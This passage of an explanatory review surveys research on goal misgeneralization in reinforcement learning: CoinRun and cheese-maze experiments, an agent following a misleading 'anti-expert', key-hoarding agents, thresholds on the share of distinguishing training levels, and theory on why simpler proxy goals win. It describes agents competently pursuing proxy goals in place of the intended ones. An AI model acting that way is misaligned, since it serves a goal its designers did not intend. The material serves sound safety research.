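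The policy in the proof is also somewhat contrived. In a maze where walls seal off the corner but not the cheese, it is chosen to lose more than C, for example by sitting still, but a trained corner-seeking mouse might well go to the cheese.

A designer would also find it hard to use the theorem to predict the result of training, because ε is the amount by which a training run falls short of the best possible return. Nobody chooses this amount, and measuring it requires knowing the best possible return. That return is easy to compute for a maze by finding shortest paths, but in most tasks nobody knows it. In the corner maze, only an experiment could have shown that ordinary training would keep producing corner-seeking mice until roughly a tenth of the levels were distinguishing.

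### Can an observer predict the agent from its behavior?

A training score doesn't settle what an agent will do elsewhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much more a designer can learn by watching the agent closely. They assume that the agent behaves as if it had a causal model of the world, which describes how each variable depends on the others and on hidden factors, and that it makes the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. The observer sees situations, decisions and results, including the utility, but not the model.

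They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer watches it. Even so, the observer may be unable to predict its behavior elsewhere. In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B for five equally common kinds of patient, two of which have a certain level of blood pressure. A works for 40% of all patients and B for 60%. A second drug then brings everyone to that level of blood pressure. Under one causal model that fits all the data, A now works for 20% of patients and B for 80%. Under another that fits equally well, A works for 80% and B for 40%. The models can differ because the data include no patients of the other three kinds with that blood pressure. An observer who doesn't know which model the system has cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

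Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. When the change fixes some variables at known values, they prove exactly when the observer can rule out a decision. If the result is either success or failure and the observer has no further information about the case, the test compares the worst case for one decision with the best case for the other. The worst case is that the decision fails for everyone the data do not cover, and the best case is that it succeeds for all of them.

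In the medical example, the data cover 40% of patients. B worked for all of these, so its worst case across all patients is 0.4. A worked for half of them, so its best case is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. B's worst case is therefore 0.4 below A's best case, and A's worst case of 0.2 is 0.8 below B's best case of 1.0, so the observer can rule out neither treatment. If the data had covered 90% of patients, and B had worked for all of these and A for none, B's worst case of 0.9 would have beaten A's best case of 0.1. The observer can make a prediction when the new condition was already common in the data and one decision was clearly better there.

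Other kinds of knowledge change the picture:

- Watching an agent that is grounded in several environments, with different variables fixed in each, gives tighter bounds.
- If the observer and the agent know only that something about certain variables has changed, and not how, no decision can ever be ruled out, whatever the data.
- If both also know how common each situation is in the new environment, some decisions may become predictable again. This was not enough in the medical example when the share of patients with the relevant blood pressure rose from 40% to 90%.
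- If the agent's model is only roughly right, or the agent ignores small differences in utility, the observer needs a wider margin to rule anything out.

The bounds are very cautious when applied to the mouse. Suppose a maze is one choice between going to the cheese and going to the corner, and the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of the mazes the observer has seen. Even for a mouse whose goal is certainly cheese, the worst case for going to the cheese is 0.01 and the best case for going to the corner is 0.99, so the observer can't rule out that it will go to the corner. The bounds are this cautious because they allow for hidden factors that affect both where the cheese is and whether going to it works. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds tighten when the observer and the agent can exclude some of these factors. A simulated maze has none, so going to the cheese gets the cheese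 wherever it is, and anyone who knew the mouse's goal could predict its choice.

The main uncertainty about the mouse is its goal, and an observer can learn much less about that from its behavior. The results so far assume that the observer can see the utility that the agent maximizes. If the agent instead maximizes an internal proxy, and the observer assumes nothing about how the proxy relates to the visible utility, the observer can infer nothing about the agent's decisions in a new environment. Bellot and colleagues recover weaker bounds by assuming that the two are correlated. In the medical example, if the system's own measure has at least a 90% chance of being good whenever the patient's test result is good, the comparisons fail by at most 0.64 and 0.82, instead of 0.4 and 0.8. With no assumed correlation, both can fail by 1, the largest amount possible.

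*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes this result as limited to proxies that stay correlated with the actual utility after the environment changes. The medical example, by contrast, assumes a correlation only in the environment that the observer has watched. But even a perfect correlation there would not help with the mouse when α is zero, because there is no record of what the mouse does when the cheese is not in the corner.

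Predicting that choice therefore requires other evidence, possibly the agent's training history. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* uses this history to predict which of two objects an agent will go to in small mazes unlike those it trained on.

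## What have policies done after training on levels that never separate the goals?

When the cheese is in the corner of every training maze, only an experiment can show whether the mouse learns to seek the cheese or the corner. Langosco and colleagues ran the first such experiments in 2022, using four modified video games. In each game, the agent kept its skills when the levels changed but used them to pursue a proxy.

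### The founding experiments

The games came from Procgen, a suite of simple arcade games with automatically generated levels. The agent saw the screen as an image and trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It saw no test levels during training. Langosco and colleagues repeated the training from several random starting points and got consistent behavior.

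In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, is the only source of points, and ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. After training, Langosco and colleagues put it in random places the character could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

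An agent that always runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it less often than that, so the coin had some influence, though too little to change the overall result.

The corner maze gave the same result. The mouse was trained with the cheese in the top-right corner. When the cheese was placed randomly after training, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

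In both of these games, the intended goal is an object and the proxy is a place or a direction. Another maze set two visual features against each other instead. The mouse trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, which was in a different place each time. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the mouse had to choose between the familiar color and the familiar shape. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to pass through the red line to get there. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this experiment with the two shapes swapped, but color wins in both accounts.)

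Whether the mouse failed here depends on what the designer wanted. The mouse was rewarded in training for reaching a yellow line, which doesn't determine whether a red line should count. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only on the assumption that the designer wanted lines. CoinRun and the corner maze are clearer cases, because the test levels still contain the same coin or cheese and the agent would still be rewarded for reaching it.

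The last game was a version of Barnett's keys and chests, where only opening chests earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

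Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the training levels in this game, which have few keys and many chests, separate the goals a little, because an unlucky layout can penalize an agent that puts keys first. The failure is also milder than in the other games, because an agent that overvalues keys usually still opens the chests, just later than it could have.

### One network, two proxies

PPO trains a network with two outputs: an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. Training uses the critic's estimates to evaluate the actor's choices. Langosco and colleagues found that in CoinRun the actor and critic had learned different proxies.

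Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In an analysis of which pixels influenced the estimates, the wall at the end stood out at least as much as the coin.

In an ordinary level, an actor that had also learned to seek the wall would behave just like one that had learned to run right. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the character could walk through the end wall. An agent seeking the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, but the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall.

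The actor learned from a critic that favored the wall, but it ended up seeking neither the wall nor the coin. A designer who used the critic to predict where the agent would go would have been wrong. Langosco and colleagues add that such a mismatch between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the correct values.

### A bad guide, leftover shields and vanishing trees

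In the Procgen games, the experimenters moved or swapped objects. Shah and colleagues studied other kinds of change, including some that the agent causes itself.

For their example of an agent that follows a misleading partner, they used one that another team had trained to learn by imitation. In a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, the agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. Often a partner bot that knew the order was present, then disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner was gone.

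Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed it and kept losing reward, although standing still or moving at random would usually have produced a score of 0 or 1. The agent also received its latest reward as an input, so it had the information to detect that something was wrong.

Whenever a partner was present in training, following it was right. Stretches without a partner resemble the maze with the sealed corner, because they reward the intended behavior but never penalize following. The agent was also trained to predict where the partner was, which may have made the partner more prominent, but the agent received no reward for following.

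In the monster gridworld, the agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses a point each time it collides with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, it loses no points and the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. There are five monsters, five shields and five apples at the start. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and then collect apples.

Shah and colleagues trained one group of agents on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested them on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 200-step episodes picked up shields no faster than a random agent once the monsters were gone.

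This is not strictly a case of α = 0. Shah and colleagues note that the short episodes did contain information that separates the two goals, since the agent sometimes earned points for apples and never earned any for a shield. The result was also less extreme than in CoinRun, because the agents' behavior fell somewhere between always seeking shields and seeking them only when there were monsters. The example is interesting because nobody changed the level. The agent reached a situation it had seldom seen by running for longer than in training and succeeding.

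The tree gridworld has no separate test. An agent earns a point for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first the agent is so bad at chopping that any improvement helps, whether the goal is to chop sustainably or as fast as possible. As it improves, it wipes out the trees in most copies of the environment and earns almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learns to mostly leave the trees alone when there are six or fewer. In a version where trees cannot grow back from zero, the agent never recovers.

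Whether this example belongs with the others is debatable. The agent had not yet experienced scarcity, and it changed its behavior once it had, as also happens in ordinary learning from mistakes. Shah and colleagues classify the example as goal misgeneralization by treating everything the agent has experienced so far as its training data.

They also caution that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice. The agent with the misleading partner is an exception, because nobody built that environment to cause the failure.

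### Replications

Researchers have repeated the CoinRun experiment more directly than any other example. Shah and colleagues trained agents on it with a different algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged the results over ten training runs. The agents again ran to the end of the level. They scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, which suggests that they got coins only by accident. This result is somewhat stronger than the original, in which the coin had a slight influence.

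Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, reproduced the failure with PPO and then looked for signs that the agent's internal features represented the coin. They trained a second policy on the test levels to decide at each step whether to let the agent act or hand control to an expert. A version given the screen image handed over control 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A version given only the agent's internal features handed over control 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% of the time without it, and it seemed to respond to ledges rather than the coin.

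Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, because a policy can fail to use information it has. But the lack of a coin representation would explain why the agent runs past the coin. During training, an agent could earn every point by running right, so it had little need to recognize coins.

Poor perception cannot be the whole explanation for these results. The coin takes up only a few pixels, so the agent may ignore it because it can't pick it out. But in 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt three of the 2022 games as grid mazes, where the mouse receives a map with a separate layer for the cheese. They included training runs with α at zero, and ordinary training still produced mice that went to the corner.

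Their version of the color-and-shape maze puts the cheese on a dish in training and separates the two in the test. Touching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes there first can't get the cheese. They deliberately encouraged the mouse to rely on the dish by showing it in six identical layers of the map and the cheese in only one. They didn't need to encourage the proxy this way in the corner maze.

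### How to tell a proxy from plain failure

A mouse that rarely reaches the cheese when it has been moved from the corner may still be running to the corner, or it may be getting lost. Low return alone doesn't distinguish the two.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also measure the mouse's return on non-distinguishing levels, which shows whether it can navigate a maze at all, and its *proxy return* on distinguishing levels, which is the reward it would have earned there for reaching the corner. A mouse that does well on both but seldom gets the displaced cheese has kept its ability to navigate and uses it to reach the corner. Good scores on the familiar levels alone would not be enough to show this, since a mouse may navigate well there and still lose that ability when the cheese moves.

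Walls cut off the corner in about three out of ten distinguishing levels, so even a mouse that reaches the corner whenever it can collects the proxy reward in only about seven out of ten. Some cheese is also out of reach, so it is fairer to compare a mouse's cheese score with that of a mouse trained only on distinguishing levels than with a perfect score. An average score can also hide where a mouse succeeds, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and starting square fixed and tested a mouse with the cheese in each of 122 positions.

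The method also requires writing down the proxy as a reward function, which is difficult for keys and chests because an agent might overvalue keys slightly or greatly, and each degree corresponds to a different reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead use the average number of keys the agent carries. Since the test levels have only three chests, an agent that carries more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake.

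Langosco and colleagues propose a more general test that does not require a single proxy in advance. It builds on a framework by Orseau and colleagues, which asks whether a path looks more like the work of an *agent*, which heads for a goal, or of a *device*, which follows fixed reactions. For a path τ (tau), they compute two probabilities:

p_agent(τ) = Σ P(R) × p(τ | R), summed over possible goals R

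p_device(τ) = Σ P(d) × p(τ | d), summed over possible devices d

P(R) and P(d) are the probabilities assigned beforehand to each goal and each device. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test is low and p_agent is, on average, the larger of the two. The same calculation shows which goals best explain the path.

They tried this out on a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals were the squares of the grid. An agent heads for its goal but makes some share of its moves at random. A device chooses its move according to what is directly in front of it, such as a wall or an empty square, and also makes some random moves. Both calculations average over all possible shares of random moves. The results were as follows, with lower numbers in the middle columns meaning a better explanation:

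| Behavior | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders until it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly identifies the wandering policy, but it does not distinguish the policy with the wrong goal from the one with the right goal, since both behave like agents. The reward distinguishes those two.

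The experiment is a modest validation because Langosco and colleagues wrote the paths by hand to imitate each kind of behavior, rather than taking them from a trained network. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that sensible probabilities for the goals are hard to choose. For the video games, they instead watched what the agent did and named a plausible proxy.

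The agent explanation would be more probable even if the devices were more capable, because it is so much shorter. The choice of devices might seem to rig the result, since these respond only to the cell in front of them and could hardly imitate a policy that finds its way from any square. A table that lists one move for every square could imitate it perfectly, and is arguably still a device. But there are so many possible tables that, if all are equally likely, a path through 20 different squares has a probability of (1/4)^20, or about one in a trillion. An agent only has to have the right target out of 400, so the same path has a probability of 1/400 if there is one shortest route and no random moves.

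### Disputes over ability and goals

Some researchers apply the label without such tests. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports goal misgeneralization in a small grid with lava, where the policy is a decision tree that a person can read. The agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent also got stuck when they turned its view upside down, and they used this as an example of a failure that is *not* about goals. Without evidence that the agent in the lava grid was heading for something else, its failure looks more like a loss of ability.

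The finding about the missing coin means that the best-known example of goal misgeneralization might count as a failure of ability under Shah and colleagues' definition. If a CoinRun agent has no internal representation of coins, the little extra tuning they allow may not be enough to teach it to seek them. A reasonable reply is that their standard compares this tuning with learning the task from scratch, and an agent that can already dodge enemies and jump over gaps has much less left to learn.

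*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts that behavior can sensibly be described in terms of goals and abilities, but finds that the inside of an agent does not divide as neatly. It studies agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. Judging a target requires knowing how to reach it, which is an ability, but an agent that misjudges pursues a bad target, which looks like having the wrong goal. Better estimates reduce both kinds of failure. This is a reason not to infer from behavioral tests that an agent stores its goal in a separate, faulty part, though it does not undermine the tests themselves.

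### How bad is "low reward"?

Both definitions from 2022 require bad performance in the test, but neither gives a threshold. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out this gap and examine the usual reference points.

A policy can have high regret, the measure that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, and still do more good than harm. Comparing a policy with the worst possible one does not help either, because the worst policy is what a malicious agent would follow, while the usual worry is about agents that do damage as a side effect. Shah and colleagues compare some of their agents with one that acts at random. Marklund and colleagues object that this comparison means different things in different environments, because random actions are almost harmless in some and very destructive in others.

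They propose two other reference points. The *baseline value* is what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and anything below it is harmful. The *orthogonal value* is the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what the designer wants, such as a world whose contents are arranged at random. Performance is catastrophic to degree η (eta), a number from 0 to 1, if:

value ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

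In one example, people have already brought a grid world close to its best state and keep improving it. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that lowers the value to 3.9 undoes half of the benefit, and η is 0.5.

Some of the experiments look different when the agent is compared with having no agent. An empty maze has a value of zero because nobody gets the cheese, and a corner-seeking mouse that gets no cheese also earns zero. Its regret is as large as it can be, but it has done no harm. The agent that followed the anti-expert ended up below zero, so it was worse than having no agent. The degree η has no useful meaning for the cheese maze, because its definition makes sense only when the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value, and an empty maze contains nothing valuable for a mouse to destroy.

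The objection matters most when someone uses these experiments as evidence of danger, and less when they want to find out which goal a policy learned. For the latter, the best possible return is a natural reference point because it shows how much the policy gave up in a level where it could have reached the cheese. The proxy return then shows what it pursued instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do set a threshold, the constant C, although they measure it from the best possible return.

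### Testing for consistent preferences

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* describes newer experiments in which agents train in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. The test mazes contain two objects, and often neither is the one from training. The researchers trained 108 agents, 96 of them on two different objects in succession, and tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Without naming a proxy or a threshold, they recorded which object the agent reached first, and counted separately the episodes in which it reached neither within 200 steps.

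Training did not constrain these choices, so the agents might have chosen erratically. To check, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the difference between two objects' scores determines how often the agent picks one over the other. For example, if an agent picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should pick A over C about 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

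The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, where guessing would have got about half right. This test measures the direction of each preference, not its strength. Still, it is evidence of goal-like behavior across far more situations than the earlier experiments covered, and the researchers did not have to guess beforehand what the agents would pursue.

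## How many distinguishing levels does ordinary training need?

If a mouse has only ever seen cheese in the corner, the simplest remedy is to put the cheese somewhere else in a few of its training mazes. These mazes don't need to be chosen cleverly, because ordinary training samples from a fixed mix that can include them. The question is how large their share α of the mix must be before the mouse goes to the cheese.

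### Early answers from CoinRun

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was placed randomly instead of at the right-hand end, and then tested them on levels with randomly placed coins. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents run past it far less often, and higher percentages reduced this further. The researchers separately counted how often an agent died or got stuck, so that they would not mistake incompetence for a wrong goal.

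With 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that 2% was the smallest nonzero share tested in the experiment, so the threshold in CoinRun could be anywhere below that.

In their replication, Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within a stretch of the level, with positions spaced a tenth of the level's length apart and equally likely, and varied how far the stretch extended from the end. When it covered only the rightmost 20%, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. The 20% refers to distance along the level, not the share of levels in which the coin moved. If the coin is equally likely to be 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along, it lies short of the end in about two levels out of three. The replication therefore moved the coin in more levels than the other experiment did, but only by a short distance.

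Small displacements worked less well in the corner maze. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse did better as the region grew, but, somewhat to their surprise, it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A mouse that heads for the corner and then picks up any cheese nearby loses very little reward, because with their discount factor of 0.999, a ten-step detour reduces the reward by about 1%. A mouse that stayed in the corner would lose most of its reward once the region was more than a few squares wide, because the cheese would seldom be exactly there.

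The difference between the two games may come from what the agent sees. CoinRun shows only the part of the level around the character, so a coin near the end looks much like a coin in the middle. The maze is visible all at once, so cheese near the corner looks different from cheese in the center. Neither paper tests this explanation.

Shah and colleagues also stopped agents from overvaluing shields in their monster gridworld without changing its levels. They trained agents on 100-step episodes instead of 25-step ones, which let the agents see the world without monsters. These agents behaved almost exactly like agents that trained on the full 200 steps.

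### Three gridworlds with an adjustable mix

To study much smaller shares, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three gridworlds in 2025 and wrote two level generators for each. One generator produces levels that are mostly non-distinguishing, and the other produces levels that are mostly distinguishing:

| Gridworld | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Mostly non-distinguishing levels | Mostly distinguishing levels |
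|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on a random free square |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish on the same random square | Cheese and dish placed independently |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

All three use 13-by-13 mazes with random walls, and the mouse sees everything relevant, including the keys it is carrying. In Keys and Chests, the episode ends once the mouse has opened three chests, because either the keys or the chests have run out by then.

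Keys and Chests levels are harder to sort into the two classes than the cheese mazes. Picking up two keys before visiting a chest can be the fastest plan, so the best order depends on the layout. In some levels with ten keys, all the keys lie on the way to the chests, and a mouse that overvalues keys loses nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore classify these levels only approximately, by the number of keys and chests.

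Each round of training used a fresh batch of levels, with each level drawn from the distinguishing generator with probability α and from the other generator otherwise. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and added 0 and 1 for comparison. They trained the mice with PPO for 200 million steps in the two cheese gridworlds and 400 million in Keys and Chests, then measured each mouse's average return on 256 distinguishing levels.

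### Where the failure stops

In Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, ordinary training produced mice that pursued the proxy until α reached around 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, around 1% was enough to prevent this. Below these thresholds, the mice still did well on the non-distinguishing levels and earned a high proxy return on the distinguishing ones, so they were competently pursuing the proxy rather than getting lost.

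Even 1% of the training levels can amount to thousands of mazes. Each round of training ran 256 mazes in parallel for 128 steps, so a run of 200 million steps used about 1.6 million mazes if each round used new ones. At α = 1%, the mouse in Cheese in the Corner would then have met about 16,000 mazes with the cheese in a random place, yet it still learned to run to the corner. In Keys and Chests, which trained for twice as many steps, about 31,000 distinguishing levels were also too few.

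These results give a rough idea of ε, the shortfall at which training stops. The discount factor was again 0.999, so a mouse that reaches the cheese gets nearly the full point however long its path. About 7% of the mazes from the distinguishing generator have no route to the cheese. In the others, a mouse that sits in the corner loses at most one point, so its training average falls short of the best by at most 0.0093 when α is 1% and 0.093 when α is 10%. In Cheese in the Corner, 200 million steps of training left the smaller loss in place but mostly eliminated the larger one. In Cheese on a Dish, the same number of steps eliminated a loss of about 0.01. So the same training method can stop at quite different shortfalls, even in two mazes that look very similar.

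The average return also does not show how a mouse improves. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese around a single maze, mice trained with a higher α generally found it in more positions, but some failed in particular positions despite succeeding elsewhere. A mouse above the threshold may therefore still fail for some cheese positions.

Raising α to 1 can also hurt performance. In Keys and Chests, mice trained only on levels with many keys did worse on levels with few keys, which they had never seen. Performance did not drop this way in the cheese gridworlds, perhaps because a mouse that can find cheese anywhere can also find it in the corner or on a dish.

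### Training for longer

A designer who cannot find more distinguishing levels can still train for longer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training from 200 million to 1,500 million steps in Cheese on a Dish, where it had done best, with three runs per setting. At α = 0.001, the mice gradually stopped pursuing the dish. At lower values of α, the extra training helped less and less and did not eliminate the failure. Most of the regret-based methods did better at those values within 200 million steps.

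This agrees with the earlier bound of ε/α on the average regret in distinguishing training levels. Longer training should lower ε, but a smaller α offsets the gain. A mouse that always chooses the dish loses only about a thousandth of a point on average at α = 0.001, and about a hundred-thousandth at α = 0.00001, so training has to keep improving the policy long after the average score looks perfect.

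Counting the distinguishing mazes leads to a similar conclusion. The approximate numbers, again assuming a new maze for every 128 steps, are:

| α | Distinguishing mazes in 200 million steps | Distinguishing mazes in 1,500 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16,000 | 117,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,600 | 12,000 |
| 0.0001 | 160 | 1,200 |
| 0.00001 | 16 | 120 |

The long run at α = 0.001 included nearly as many distinguishing mazes as the short run at 0.01, and both trained the mouse to go to the cheese. The long run at 0.0001 included fewer than the short run at 0.001, and both failed. So in this gridworld, a mouse may need something like ten thousand distinguishing mazes. That number can't hold for every environment, because 16,000 were too few in Cheese in the Corner.

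A result by Elliott and colleagues suggests that the required training grows slightly faster than the distinguishing levels become rare. Their idealized learner, which prefers a simpler policy while its data are limited, switches to a more complex policy with lower regret at a critical number of episodes, n*, which satisfies:

n* / log n* = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)

A corner-seeking mouse has regret only on distinguishing levels, so the difference in regret is roughly proportional to α. If the difference in complexity stays the same, making distinguishing levels ten times rarer makes the right-hand side ten times larger. An increase from 100 to 1,000, for example, raises n* from about 650 to about 9,100, a factor of 14. The formula is only a guide for real training, because nobody has established exactly how the idealized learner relates to the methods that train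 neural networks.

Elliott and colleagues also trained networks in a simplified Cheese in the Corner, with no inner walls and a more basic algorithm than PPO. In one run, the cheese was in a random place in about two thirds of the episodes. The mouse first learned to move up and left, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the top-left region but passed through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. Stopping training early would have produced a corner-seeking mouse, even though the share of distinguishing levels was far above 10%.

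### Why no percentage works everywhere

The 1% and 10% thresholds are specific to particular experiments. Even the comparison with CoinRun is loose, because the training settings differed as well as the games. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments used ten times the learning rate of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' cheese gridworlds, and ten times the bonus for varied actions. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment to the network.

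That bonus could matter a lot. A mouse that runs straight to an empty corner and stays there gets no reward and little indication of what it should have done. Training can reinforce going to the displaced cheese only if the mouse sometimes reaches it by chance, so a mouse that still explores learns more from a rare level. In Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a mouse is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance in distinguishing levels, because chests are so scarce there.

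The threshold also depends on what the mouse observes. In Cheese on a Dish, the 1% figure applies when six layers of the map show the dish, and ordinary training does better when only one layer does.

The contents of the rare levels matter too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated Cheese in the Corner with the displaced cheese confined to a square region around the corner, then tested the mice with cheese anywhere in the maze. Ordinary training did badly for every size of region, so enlarging the region was not enough to make it work. But because the scores were low throughout, the experiment gives little evidence about how much a small region hurts. The 2022 maze experiment is better evidence on that point, because the mouse improved as the region grew.

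Mixing the levels evenly throughout training could also affect the result. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained to reach one object and then another kept some preference for the first object's features, even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. The experiments did not vary α, but they suggest that distinguishing levels could have a different effect if they appear only after the mouse has learned to run to the corner.

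No existing theory combines these factors into a prediction. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a collection of open problems for mathematicians, includes the problem of developing a theory that predicts how systems generalize to unfamiliar situations. It illustrates the problem with a one-dimensional version of CoinRun.

Even a known threshold would be hard to use outside an experiment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could set α because they had chosen the proxy and written a generator that separates it from the intended goal. A designer who has not thought of the proxy cannot tell whether α is 10% or zero. For example, moving the cheese around the maze does not separate the cheese from a dish that always moves with it. Shah and colleagues consider this need for foresight a core difficulty with adding variety to training.

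## Why does a policy settle on one goal when both fit?

When corner-seeking and cheese-seeking earn the same reward, the reward can't explain why ordinary training keeps producing corner-seeking mice, so something in the learning method must favor them. The corner policy may be simpler. Some features of a maze may also be easier for the network to learn than others, or early training may push the network toward a goal that later training builds on.

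### Simpler policies take up more room

The blog post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives an informal version of the first idea. It conjectures that a simple goal fixes fewer of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, than a complicated one does. In a network with three parameters, a goal that fixes one parameter leaves a plane of settings that work, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line. A search through the settings is more likely to run into the plane. In CoinRun, going to the end of the level should fix fewer parameters than going there and also picking up the coin.

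Elliott and colleagues prove a result of this kind for an idealized learner. It extends *singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed for learning from fixed data. The learner does not commit to one setting of the parameters. It spreads its probability over all settings w, and after n episodes the probability of each is proportional to:

exp(−n G_n(w)) × φ(w)

G_n(w) estimates that setting's average regret from the episodes so far, and φ is the distribution before any training. The episodes usually come from other policies, such as earlier versions of the same network, so the estimate gives more weight to episodes that w would have been likely to produce.

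Many settings produce nearly the same behavior, so a policy corresponds to a region of settings, and what counts is the region's total probability. The negative logarithm of this probability, before scaling the total over all settings to one, is the region's *free energy*. A region with low free energy has a high probability. For large n, the free energy is approximately:

F = nG + λ log n

Here G is the regret at the best setting in the region, log is the natural logarithm, and λ (lambda) is the *local learning coefficient*, a measure of complexity that describes how fast the region shrinks as we demand lower regret. Suppose a policy needs exact values for k parameters, and regret grows with the square of each error. The settings within ε of the lowest regret then fill a volume proportional to ε^(k/2), so λ is k/2. A policy that needs fewer exact values has a smaller λ and fills a larger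 volume. In real networks the parameters interact, so λ usually can't be found by counting parameters.

We can now compare the two mice. Let δG be the extra regret of the corner-seeking policy and δλ the extra complexity of the cheese-seeking one. Then:

F(corner) − F(cheese) = n δG − δλ log n

The regret term grows in proportion to n, but the complexity term grows only in proportion to log n. The corner policy can therefore be more probable at first, but it eventually becomes less probable if δG is positive. Setting the two terms equal gives the earlier formula for the switch, n*/log n* = δλ/δG.

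As an example with invented numbers, suppose δλ = 20 and the corner-seeking mouse loses half a point on an average distinguishing level, so δG = 0.5α.

| α | δG | δλ/δG | Episodes before the switch (n*) | Distinguishing levels among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 4,000 | about 43,000 | about 430 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 40,000 | about 527,000 | about 530 |

When distinguishing levels are ten times rarer, the learner needs only about a quarter more of them before it switches.

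The switch is also abrupt, because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At α = 0.01, the odds after 40,000 episodes are about 150,000 to 1 in favor of the corner. After 45,000, they are about 45,000 to 1 in favor of the cheese. (This ignores the smaller terms that the formula leaves out.)

Elliott and colleagues point out that even an ideal learner of their kind would choose a corner-seeking policy for the mouse after so few episodes. The result may therefore not be due only to an imperfect optimizer or a limited computing budget, as is usually assumed when training falls short of the best policy. On this account, the shortfall ε arises partly because the learner trades some performance for a simpler policy.

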